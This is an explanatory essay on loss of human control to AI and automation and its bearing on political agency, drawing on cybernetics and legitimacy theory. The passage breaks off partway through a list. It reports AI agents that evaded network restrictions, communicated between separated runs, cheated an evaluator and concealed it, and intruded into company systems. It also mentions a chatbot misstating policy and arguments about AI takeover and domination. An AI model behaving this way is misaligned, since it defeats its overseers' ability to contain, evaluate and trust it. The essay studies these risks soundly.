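# Loss of human control through automation and AI: what it means and why it matters for political agency

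## What do people mean when they say humans are losing control?

Humans lose control when they can no longer reliably bring about what they decide, because machines, or institutions that depend on machines, now make many of the decisions. Engineers, lawyers, political theorists and AI safety researchers (who study how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm) all use the phrase "loss of human control", but they often mean different things by it.

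Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. The activity stopped, so the failure to restrain the agents was temporary. The Panel worries that stopping it is little evidence of whether people could stop a more capable system.

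In the second case, which is imaginary, a country's banks use software to price mortgages, its tax authority uses it to pick which returns to audit, and its news services use it to order what each citizen reads. Parliament passes a law to help people in poor districts buy homes, but the lending models reprice the loans and the number of approvals stays the same. The regulator adjusts the rule and the banks retrain their models, but approvals still do not change. Officials cannot work out which of several systems produces the result, and the banks no longer employ anyone who could assess the loans by hand. Voters and their representatives cannot get what they decided on, even though every system does what its owner bought it to do.

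### Two senses of one phrase

Most definitions in AI safety fit the OpenAI case. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Panel says people have lost control when they cannot reliably steer, limit or stop an autonomous AI system. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

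*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares many definitions of loss of control and finds no consensus. They differ on how intelligent the system has to be, whether humans lose control or only oversight, and whether they could get it back. But nearly all of them describe an AI system that humans can no longer direct. Stix and colleagues exclude "human disempowerment" because they consider it too uncertain for their method. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control from the developer's standpoint, as when the developer can no longer predict or steer the system's behaviour.

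There are decent reasons to define loss of control narrowly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the strict definition because people who plan for emergencies need to know which events count as one. Without such a limit, the term technically includes a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date".

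The imaginary country falls outside these definitions. The nearest established term is "passive" loss of control, which the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied to cases where people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In "active" loss, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Researchers have given most of their attention to active loss that nobody intended. The 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, and the report discusses some of the passive kind under human autonomy.

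In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. They observe that writers often imply that the first leads to the second without showing how. They also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can examine has lost some control over its proceedings, even though no AI has replaced the judge.

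This second, broader sense is the main subject here. One drawback is that there may be no moment when anyone could say control was lost. According to Chin and colleagues, some critics also object that people cannot lose control they never had. No government ever fully controlled its housing market, but control comes in degrees, and one can still ask whether a government has less of it than it had ten years ago.

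### The basic terms

*Automation* means having a machine do a task or make a decision that people used to handle. A thermostat that switches the boiler on and off is an example. *Algorithmic decision-making* means using software to make, score or rank decisions about people or policy, whether or not a person approves them. It includes a bank's software scoring a loan application, even if a clerk signs the letter. Some authors reserve the term "automated decision-making" for cases with no human involvement. The wider usage is safer because the clerk may just be following the score.

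An *AI agent* is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, with little instruction about how to reach it. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, treat agency as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the less its users specify the method, the more directly it affects the world without a person in between, the more it acts as if it were pursuing a measurable objective, and the further ahead it plans. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination and the car works out the rest, including split-second manoeuvres that leave no time to consult anyone. A factory robot may run longer without an operator and still be much less of an agent, because everything it does concerns the one product in front of it.

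*Practical control* is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably bring them about, regardless of who is legally in charge. A tenant has practical control of the temperature if turning the heating dial to 20 degrees brings the room to 20 degrees. *Formal authority* is the recognised right to decide. Suppose the landlord installs software that controls the heating for the whole building and ignores the tenant's dial. If the lease still gives the tenant the right to set the heating, the tenant keeps formal authority but loses practical control, because the software now sets the temperature.

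*Political agency* is people's ability, alone and together, to shape the rules and decisions they live under. For example, parents who want slower traffic outside a school exercise it when they petition the council, the council lowers the speed limit, and the cars slow down.

### What control is not

Someone who writes to a newspaper about the national budget may have some influence on it, but to control it they would have to be able to count on the result. Chin and colleagues therefore exclude luck from control, since a lottery winner did not control the draw. They also exclude anything that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise.

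Power over others is different again. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook and so stays hungry. Similarly, a health minister can command thousands of officials and still fail to shorten the queue for an operation. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, points out that self-control is usually good while control over other people is not, with slavery as the extreme case. A demand for "more human control" is therefore vague unless it specifies which humans should have control and over what.

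Personal autonomy overlaps with control without being the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires that a person's values and motives be authentically their own as well as that the person be able to act on them. Someone whose video feed has slowly taught them what to want may go on getting everything they want. By the definition above this person has practical control, and it is their autonomy that is in doubt. (Engineers also call a machine autonomous when it runs for a long time without an operator. That kind of autonomy, as Chai and Railton note, tends to come at the expense of human control.)

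People can remain responsible after they lose control. Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent shifts no moral responsibility onto it, and compare this to an employer who hires carelessly and is liable when the employee does harm. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the Panel's preliminary report for defining AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, and expects policies that rely on the report to repeat the omission. This criticism applies with some force to the phrase "humans are losing control", which also leaves out who did what. In the imaginary country, particular people chose, bought and installed each of the systems.

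### When delegation becomes loss

Handing a decision to someone else need not mean losing control of it. Delegation, in the sense used here, is handing a decision to another person or a machine while keeping the ability to check it, overrule it and take it back. Patients do this with doctors and are usually better off. Economists describe such arrangements with principal-agent theory, in which a principal gives a task to an agent whose incentives and information differ from the principal's own. Chan and colleagues apply the theory to people and algorithms. Because of those differences, a principal who assumes that control is still there may be wrong, and it makes sense to test for it:

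- Can the person check the decision?
- Can the person overrule it?
- Can the person take the task back at a bearable cost?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the person has delegated. A clear no to any of them means the person has lost some practical control, whatever their formal authority.

Drivers who use a satnav usually keep control of their route. They can compare its directions with the road signs, ignore a turn, or switch it off and find the way from memory. But they can lose that last ability without anyone deciding that they should, and a driver who has followed a satnav for ten years may no longer know the way. There is some evidence of a similar decline in another skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI support. This is one study in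 one field, but it suggests that taking a task back can become harder even while the machine is working perfectly well.

Tax office software that selects returns for audit and calculates what people owe is harder to judge, because the answer depends on whose control is in question. An inspector who doubts a demand can open the file, compare it with the receipts and cancel the demand, provided the software shows the grounds for it. For a single file, then, the inspector has delegated. The head of the office faces millions of returns and may have let go the staff who used to assess them by hand. Taking the whole task back could require years of hiring and training, more than most offices could bear. The taxpayer never handed anything over and has at most a right of appeal. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that control is always relative to who has it and at what level.

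When a trading algorithm buys and sells in fractions of a second, nobody can examine or overrule an individual order before it goes through. The firm can set limits on losses in advance and shut the program down, so it may control its total exposure without controlling individual trades. Whether it can take the task back depends mostly on its competitors. People trading by hand cannot match the speed of other firms' machines, so taking the task back would mean leaving that line of business. A large bank could bear this, but a firm that does nothing else could not. "Bearable" is the loosest word in the test, and people will disagree about what it covers.

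### Wiener, Winner and the present debate

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, anticipated problems like the trading case. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can do things their makers do not understand. The subtitle warns that machines that learn may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any such strategy, but the machine could act before they did, making their criticism too late to matter. He concluded that people should make sure beforehand that the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. His example was a machine that learns to fight a war by playing a war game. If the rules for scoring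 victory do not match what the country wants, the machine may achieve victory under those rules at the expense of the country's survival.

This worry predates Wiener. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* traces it to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which the computing pioneer Alan Turing later cited. Wiener's lasting contribution is his argument about speed, which applies to both senses of loss of control because a machine can act too fast for its supervisors to keep up while doing exactly what they bought it to do.

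In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) studied "technics-out-of-control" as a theme in political thought. The critic Evgeny Morozov, recommending the book on Five Books, describes it as a survey of how thinkers from Karl Marx to Lewis Mumford and Herbert Marcuse understood technology as a social force. He praises Winner for treating technology as a political phenomenon instead of as a set of gadgets or a kind of magic. One of Winner's ideas, which Mars Hill Audio presents in an excerpt, is "reverse adaptation": people adjust their ends to suit the technical means they have. For example, a school might buy marking software and then start to set only the kinds of question the software can mark. The teachers would pass all three parts of the delegation test, because they could check the marks, overrule them and return to marking by hand. Yet the software would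 have changed what they are trying to do. This is a difficulty for the test because practical control includes setting goals as well as reaching them.

Systems of the kind Wiener described have come into use since 1977. Chai and Railton list AI systems that pilot vehicles, make financial trades, regulate dangerous industrial processes and propose diagnoses. Evidence on the active kind of loss has also started to accumulate. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-replication and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Their evidence covers systems released up to mid-2025, so it predates the OpenAI incident, which the UN Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio described as happening "in a real system, not a laboratory".

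Legislators have also taken up the term. The EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers of AI models must assess, and California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the critical safety incidents that they must report. Both are concerned with models that escape human direction. The lenders in the imaginary country could probably comply with both without bringing parliament any closer to getting its houses.

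Chin and colleagues complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They conclude from this that people can lose control to systems far less capable than a superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time.

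## What does it take for a person or a group to be in control?

Engineers have precise definitions of control, but these suit machines best. In a textbook control system, someone adjusts an input, such as the flow of fuel, so that an output, such as temperature, behaves as they want. A teacher can be in control of a classroom, and a party in control of a parliament, without any such input to adjust. To cover all of these cases, Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They define a goal as a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone wants. The term "practical control" is shorthand for this idea of control.

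Each condition rules out some cases. Travelling faster than light is not an attainable goal, winning the lottery cannot be done reliably, and the sun will rise whatever anyone does. What is attainable also depends on the time and on who is trying. A moon landing was out of reach for most of history but had become plausible by the middle of the twentieth century. Reliability can be a number, as when engineers aim to keep equipment working 95% of the time, or a rough understanding, as when a traveller expects to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

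Chin and colleagues separate the *entity*, which sets a goal, from the *system*, which the entity uses to reach it. In a heated office the two are easy to tell apart, because the manager chooses 20 degrees and the thermostat and boiler deliver it. In politics they are seldom so distinct. When the United States decided to put a man on the moon, the work took up to 400,000 people across government and private companies, so the government was both the entity and part of the system. An entity also does not need a chain of command. The mathematicians who published under the shared name Nicolas Bourbaki from the 1930s set out to rewrite modern mathematics in rigorous form, and they were held together mostly by a common ideal of what mathematics should be.

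On this account, to be in control an entity must be able to set and reset its goals, its system must have a working control loop and enough variety in its responses, and the goals of the system's parts must fit with the entity's own. If any of these four conditions fails, the entity loses some control.

### Setting and resetting goals

Chin and colleagues argue that control includes the ability to abandon goals, since even people who are in control will miss some of them. They give the example of a tourist who runs into heavy traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can take another road, book a later flight, or call off the trip after hearing of a storm at the destination. Each change gives up a lower goal to protect a higher one, such as having a holiday or staying safe. A tourist who refuses to leave the planned route may lose both the flight and the holiday.

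Some people and groups cannot set goals at all, such as a patient in a coma or a parliament too deadlocked to pass any bill. Others set goals they cannot reach and weaken themselves in the attempt. For example, an unemployed person who applies only for jobs far beyond their qualifications may end up too poor to pursue even modest plans. Goals can also drift, so a research community that begins by trying to publish good research may end up trying to publish as much as possible.

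AI can make a goal hard to drop. An organisation that has paid heavily for an AI system built to pursue one goal may keep that goal because replacing the system would cost too much. This scenario is hypothetical, but Chin and colleagues also give several real cases under goal-setting, including one about overconfidence. In early 2026 Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chipmaker AMD, complained publicly that after an update to Anthropic's model Claude, the team was using 80 times as many requests to get worse results. Chin and colleagues relate this to the wider danger that people who rely on AI tools will set goals they wrongly believe they can reach. The case fits this danger only loosely, because the tool seems to have served the team well until it changed.

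### A working control loop

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing a situation, deciding what to do and intervening. It repeats because the situation keeps changing, partly in response to the last intervention. Managers call one version "plan, do, check, act", and soldiers call another "observe, orient, decide, act". The largest example in the paper is the ozone layer. People detected that it was thinning, decided collectively to ban the CFC gases responsible and put the bans into effect, and the layer has gradually recovered.

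Control can fail at any point in the loop. A bus company that plans routes from its timetable app's data will hardly notice elderly passengers who do not use the app, and may cut the routes they depend on. A paramedic who finds several critical patients at once may be unable to choose between them. A surgeon may choose the right operation but perform it too late.

Good decisions also require a model of how the world will react. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, formulated a theorem that any good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when the model is wrong. An automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Its driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path.

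### Requisite variety

A control loop can work as intended and still be too weak for the job. A boiler that copes with ordinary winters, for example, may not keep an office at 20 degrees in a blizzard. The law of requisite variety, from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), gives the general rule that a controller can fully control a situation only if it has at least as many distinct responses as the situation has states. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* describes it as perhaps the most famous principle in cybernetics.

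The reasoning is short. If a regulator reacts in the same way to two different disturbances, two different results follow, so at least one of them is not the result it wanted. *The Law of Requisite Variety* puts this in symbols:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, and V(R) is the variety of the regulator's responses. K is the variety the surroundings absorb without the regulator, as thick walls keep out some of the cold at night. V(E) is the variety that remains in the outcome, which regulation aims to keep small. The subtraction works if variety is measured as the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Suppose there are eight kinds of disturbance, two responses and no absorption. One of the responses has to serve for at least four of the disturbances, so at least four different outcomes remain. In base-2 logarithms, V(E) is at least 3 − 1 = 2.

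The number of available responses can be a misleading measure of control, though. A bacterium looking for food can only increase or decrease its random movement. Principia Cybernetica Web points out that it still copes with a complicated environment, because moving at random is usually enough to bring it somewhere better.

Chin and colleagues extend the idea of variety to include strength, speed, reach and numbers. A missile defence that can stop any single missile may fail against a thousand at once. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Switzerland had the aircraft to respond to an incident in 2014, but its air force kept business hours and the incident occurred outside them, so it had to call on France and Italy. Democracies need variety as well, such as a way to remove leaders between elections if their conduct threatens the democracy.

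Their AI example is Klarna, a financial technology company. In 2024 Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for a human. But Klarna lost some of its capacity to answer unusual questions. Service deteriorated badly, especially in those cases, and the company went back to hiring people.

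### Sub-goals that fit together

Most systems that matter in politics are made of people, and people have goals of their own. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one puts the other at risk. Many pairs of goals are neither. For example, a delivery driver's goal of learning the guitar in the evenings neither helps nor threatens the company's goals.

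The company has reason to care how it pays the driver. Suppose it offers a bonus for delivering every parcel, and counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans its barcode at the address. A dishonest driver can scan the barcode and keep the parcel. The driver then has full control and the company does not, even though every scanner and truck is working. Misalignment can also arise between equals, as when one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires more to raise output.

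Software can take the driver's role. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy did not allow. Chin and colleagues presume that the chatbot was optimised to appear helpful. Whether or not they are right, its behaviour clearly did not match the airline's goal.

Tighter alignment usually reduces variety. A driver who must follow every instruction to the letter, for example, cannot improvise when a road is closed. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci calls a related effect the "control paradox". To reach its larger goals, an institution may have to give up some control over details, for instance by letting skilled staff decide how to solve a hard problem.

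### In control of what, and at what level?

The question "are they in control?" is therefore incomplete unless it names a goal. Chin and colleagues express this with a function *f*(*g*, *s*), whose value is "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* has a high chance of achieving it. An entity is in control *of goal g* if it has some system available for which the value is "yes". It can be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. For example, a shepherd with a good dog controls where the flock goes without controlling each sheep.

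A loss of control can also stay at one level or spread to higher ones. If the iceberg had ruptured only four of the *Titanic*'s watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments, but the ship would probably have sailed on to New York. It ruptured five, and the crew lost the ship. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most of the passengers would probably have arrived late, and the company would still have met its higher goal of getting them there safely. Losses also differed among the people on board, since the captain lost his life as well as his ship, while some passengers lost their luggage and a few days.

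### An invented example: the claims office

If a benefits office has five reviewers who each work 150 hours a month, and it receives 10,000 claims a month, the reviewers can spend 4.5 minutes on each claim. That is enough to read the form, check a document or two and catch most errors. If AI writing tools then make it much easier to apply and the number of claims rises to 40,000 a month, the reviewers have only 67.5 seconds for each.

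The office has lost control, although no AI has gained any. People wrote the applications with AI help, and human reviewers still decide them, with formal authority over every claim. But in 67.5 seconds the reviewers often cannot tell a sound claim from a well-written false one, so they give both the same answer. Ashby's law describes this failure, in which two different disturbances get the same response.

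The reviewers could refuse to hurry. If a sound decision takes four minutes, they can decide 11,250 claims a month, and the backlog grows by 28,750 claims every month. To get back to 4.5 minutes per claim, the office would need 20 reviewers. It could also buy software to screen the claims, but whether reviewers who approve the software's choices have meaningful human control is a separate question.

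How much control the office has lost depends on its goal. If it aims to answer every claim within a month, it may still succeed by deciding each one at a glance, but if it aims to pay everyone who is entitled and nobody else, it will fail. Some of the extra 30,000 claims may come from people who were always entitled to help but could never manage the form, and the same tools have given them more control over their lives. But an applicant with a complicated case, who needed the full four and a half minutes, has lost some control.

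Scientific publishing already has this problem. Chin and colleagues describe how AI has made low-quality papers easy to produce in bulk, which has overwhelmed the people who screen them. They connect this with Brandolini's law, a 2013 remark that refuting nonsense takes ten times more energy than producing it. The loss of control depends on that imbalance, because reviewers could keep pace if AI sped up checking as much as it sped up writing.

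### Can anyone control a complex society?

Some theorists would object that the office never controlled anything. Watson and Brezovec, whose 2025 work Chin and colleagues discuss, build on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and hold that social systems reproduce themselves according to their own logic. In their view, outsiders can "perturb" such a system but never command it, and they describe control as a collapsing fantasy. They instead recommend "attunement", which means watching how a system operates and intervening in ways that make sense within its logic.

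Chin and colleagues reply that attunement looks a lot like control. The delivery company controls its drivers by watching what they do and setting constraints and incentives, so it too shapes conditions instead of issuing commands. Someone who understands a system well enough to intervene in ways that reliably lead to the outcomes they want has meaningful, if imperfect, control. Without the word "control", people would also lose a way to distinguish cases where steering works from cases where it does not.

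This is a good reply to the claim that control is impossible by its nature, but it doesn't settle the part of the disagreement that is about facts. If a political system responds unpredictably to every intervention, nobody meets the reliability condition, however carefully they monitor the system. The recovery of the ozone layer suggests that some large systems do respond as people intend, though one success can't show how common this is.

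In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee (2021) writes that "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Lee rejects "digital creationism", the belief that technology results from deliberate design, and argues that inherited tools, libraries and programming languages shape engineers' work more than their own decisions do. Users and their culture then determine which products survive. As an analogy, Lee cites the French philosopher Alain's observation that boatbuilders in Brittany copied the boats that came back, so that in a sense the sea designed them. *Are We In Control?* (Lee, 2024) concludes that even if every design decision were ethical, this would give little assurance against bad outcomes.

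Lee may well be right about humanity as a whole steering technology as a whole, but the claims office is a different entity with a smaller goal, which it used to reach and now does not. Lee also allows that people can "nudge" technology, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. If the nudges reliably bring the tanker to the port the crew chose, the crew is in control by Chin and colleagues' definition.

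The objection is still useful as a reminder that a claim of lost control needs a baseline. Anyone who makes such a claim should be able to say who was once able to achieve which outcomes. For a benefits office, researchers can look this up in old records, but for "humanity" it may be impossible to establish.

### Are "plausible" and "reliable" too loose?

Chin and colleagues set no general threshold for either word. They leave both to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so an entity can choose the standard by which it is judged. The managers of the claims office could drop the goal of paying the right people, adopt the goal of answering within a month, and announce that everything is under control. Under the definition, this could even increase their control to some degree, because an entity is in control in general when it sets only goals that it can reach. A government that gave up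 on reducing poverty could then count as more in control than one that tried and fell short. Chin and colleagues answer that control is lost when lower goals stop serving higher ones, but this test works only if someone can still identify the higher goal.

Their four requirements also overlap, so two people can explain the same failure differently and both be right. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. One could say that the seal lacked the variety to deal with the cold, or that the goal of frequent launches conflicted with the goal of safe ones. Chin and colleagues accept both descriptions and think that moving between them helps to prevent the next accident. It probably does, but it will not settle who was to blame. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, has a similar doubt about applying Ashby's law to institutions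 and whole nations, and considers the results "more art than science".

The two words are more useful in comparisons. Suppose the claims office used to decide 95% of claims correctly and now decides 70% correctly. People may disagree about whether 70% is reliable, or even whether 95% was, but if they accept the figures, they should agree that the office has less control over whether claims are decided correctly than it had before. To settle whether the office is still in control, they would have to agree in advance on the goal, the required success rate and the period. A minister worried about fraud and an applicant worried about the rent would probably choose differently, and the definition doesn't determine whose choice should apply.

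## Why does control matter for political agency if machines decide well?

When a benefits office buys software that decides 99% of claims correctly and answers within a day, it is harder to say what people lose than when the office starts to make more mistakes. Almost all applicants receive what the law entitles them to, and taxpayers pay for fewer mistakes. Both groups may get more of what they want because people make fewer of the decisions.

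### The case for leaving it to machines

Danaher criticises automated government in *The Threat of Algocracy*, but he also gives some of the best arguments for it. Tax agencies, he points out, are often short of staff, who cannot always see connections between separate pools of financial data. Software can search the data continuously and recommend audits, and the tax it helps to collect pays for public services. Danaher also notes that algorithms have made better predictions than human experts in some fields.

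Software may also be fairer. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, Danaher reports, argues that officials who choose whom to investigate have implicit biases, and that automation protects minorities by limiting the officials' discretion. Zarsky suggests that some unease about automated profiling comes from a privileged majority who prefer human officials because they can count on bias in their favour. Danaher does not endorse this, since programmers can build their biases into the software, but thinks careful design might reduce the problem.

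Suppose a city council hands its budget to software of this kind. The software decides which streets to repair, which schools get extra teachers and what a bus ticket costs. Five years later the roads are smoother, pupils read better, poor districts get a fairer share than the councillors ever gave them, and most residents are happy. The council can legally reject the software's budget each spring, but it never has, and nobody on its staff could now write one themselves.

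Someone who judges a procedure only by its results would call this an improvement. Philosophers call that view instrumentalism about legitimacy, where legitimacy is what gives public decisions rightful authority over people. Danaher thinks results cannot be all that matters, because a court could then justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it led to more accurate verdicts. But a respectful procedure that leads to terrible decisions is also unappealing, so Danaher gives weight to both the procedure and its results. On this mixed view, the smoother roads count in the software's favour, and critics have to explain what is wrong with it.

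Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, lists several dimensions of control, including whether a thing follows our values or instructions, how well we understand it, whether we can monitor it and intervene, and whether we can change or stop it. The residents' software follows their values, but they have little of the other kinds of control. There are four arguments that these should matter to them.

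### Danaher: people must be able to understand and take part

Danaher uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people interact with one another, with the relevant data and with the public. The term does not mean that computers have seized power.

The argument borrows from the philosopher David Estlund's work on "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes make government legitimate, and some people are better at identifying those outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because public procedures must be justifiable to people in terms they can understand. Danaher raises the same difficulty about algorithms:

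1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits people's scope for doing either.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of the procedures.

To illustrate the second premise, Danaher describes how Amazon stocks some of its warehouses. An algorithm assigns each item to any free shelf space, so very different products lie side by side. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that public decisions could become similarly hard to understand, because companies and governments keep many algorithms secret, machine learning can produce rules that even programmers cannot explain, and each new program depends on many others.

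The first premise needs a standard for how much understanding is enough. Danaher thinks residents need to know more than that the software picks whatever is best for the city. They should be able to examine and challenge the factors it relies on, though they need not know every technical detail.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that this oversimplifies, arguing that opacity can make government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. On this view, a critic of the city's software would have to say which right or obligation has been violated.

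### Lazar: the powerful must be able to explain themselves

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when those people cannot do the same in return. Lazar argues that those who govern must not only pursue good ends but also follow proper procedures and have the right to govern, which Lazar assumes comes from democratic authorisation.

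Lazar's publicity requirement is that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether their rulers meet these conditions. Lazar argues that citizens cannot hold officials to a rule if they cannot find out whether the officials are breaking it, and that authorising someone to govern resembles giving consent, which is doubtful when people do not know what they are consenting to. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter wardens at random and keeps no record of whom it picked. When a stranger orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident cannot tell whether the stranger is a warden. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its wardens any authority.

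To meet this requirement, officials have to show which rules the system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a small change in the data would reverse the result, and who authorised it. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network. They owe this explanation primarily to the political community as a whole, and if the details are sensitive they can give them to its representatives in private. Lazar illustrates what such explanations can reveal with Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, in which an automated system sent thousands of notices demanding that people repay benefits. A class action showed that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that high accuracy does not make up for rules the public cannot see, but that nobody needs to be able to dissect every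 output.

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Much of government lacks these features. If a judge detains a defendant because software predicts another arrest, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. A city could test its road repairs, but no trial could determine how to divide its budget between roads and schools, since that depends on what residents value.

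A harder objection is that a government might be legitimate even if its citizens cannot tell, just as a firm's accounts may be honest before an auditor has seen them. Lazar answers that equality between people depends partly on how they understand their relationship, so people lack it if they cannot tell whether others treat them as equals. This is plausible for friendship but less obviously so for decisions about a city budget.

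### Pettit: a kind master is still a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason for concern that applies even if everyone understands the decisions. He defends a republican idea of liberty, on which people are free only if nobody dominates them. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the party interfering to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them.

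Prospect recounts Pettit's example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband has enormous power over her but denies her nothing, and Pettit does not think this makes her free. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gives the example of the American colonists in the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, but declared that it still had the right to tax them as it wished. The colonists objected to the declaration even though they no longer had to pay the tax.

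*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this view to a future AI far more intelligent than people. Sparrow argues that even if the AI were well disposed towards humanity, people would live as its pets, and "the pets of kind owners are still pets". Citizens can be free under a government because they can contest its decisions and ultimately overthrow it. Sparrow thinks they could do neither with a superintelligence, and doubts that anyone could design one that would never want to harm them.

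If the residents have a master, it is probably the company that maintains the city's software, since the software has no wishes of its own. If the company could change the priorities overnight, and the council could not run the city without the company, the residents would depend on its goodwill, however well the buses ran. Pettit's view gives less reason to object when many systems produce a result that nobody chose, as in the imaginary country where parliament could not get its houses. Parliament has lost practical control there, but it is hard to say who dominates it.

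Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests Sparrow's argument by applying it to a perfectly good God, whom people could not overthrow either. If the argument works, people should also want God not to exist. Anyone who would like there to be a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises or find a relevant difference between God and a friendly AI. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* discusses a more general complaint from critics such as Gerald Gaus, that Pettit's view treats barely felt constraints as unfreedom. Lazar, who also declines to adopt Pettit's view, thinks that removing every possibility of domination is neither possible nor desirable, and prefers to count only wrongful interference and the risk of it. On Lazar's account, it matters how likely the company is to abuse its position, and a good contract might make abuse unlikely enough.

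### The value of governing together

Even if the company is trustworthy, the rules are public and the council can cancel the contract, the residents may have lost something if they no longer work out together what kind of city they want. This argument assumes that people govern themselves only when they jointly shape the terms of their shared life, and that doing so has value apart from the results. On that view, good terms set by someone or something else would not substitute for terms the residents shaped together.

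Lazar defends a version of this view, arguing that equality and self-government consist of taking part in democratic institutions that work well, so these institutions are more than a means to them. Nyholm cites a related idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who counts control over one's environment, including the right to political participation, among ten capabilities that are good as ends in themselves.

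Lazar compares a community that relies on opaque models to a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and, by chance, does very well. This person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison is persuasive, but it is a better argument for understanding decisions than for making them. A person who understood an adviser's reasons and agreed with them would still seem self-determining, even if the adviser had thought of everything first.

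Almost everyone would agree that self-government has some value, but very few people would accept a large drop in children's reading scores to get a little more of it. A community can also exercise self-government by delegating, for instance by voting to adopt the software, though the vote means less if the residents could not manage without the software five years later.

### Three forms of disempowerment

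Critics who speak of "disempowerment" may have quite different losses in mind. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

- *Domination* occurs when someone has illegitimate power over other people. A good basketball coach has power over the team but does not dominate it, because the players consent and the coach acts for their benefit.
- *Incapacitation* occurs when people lose the capacity to build a good life, for example because they can no longer get food and shelter or form friendships.
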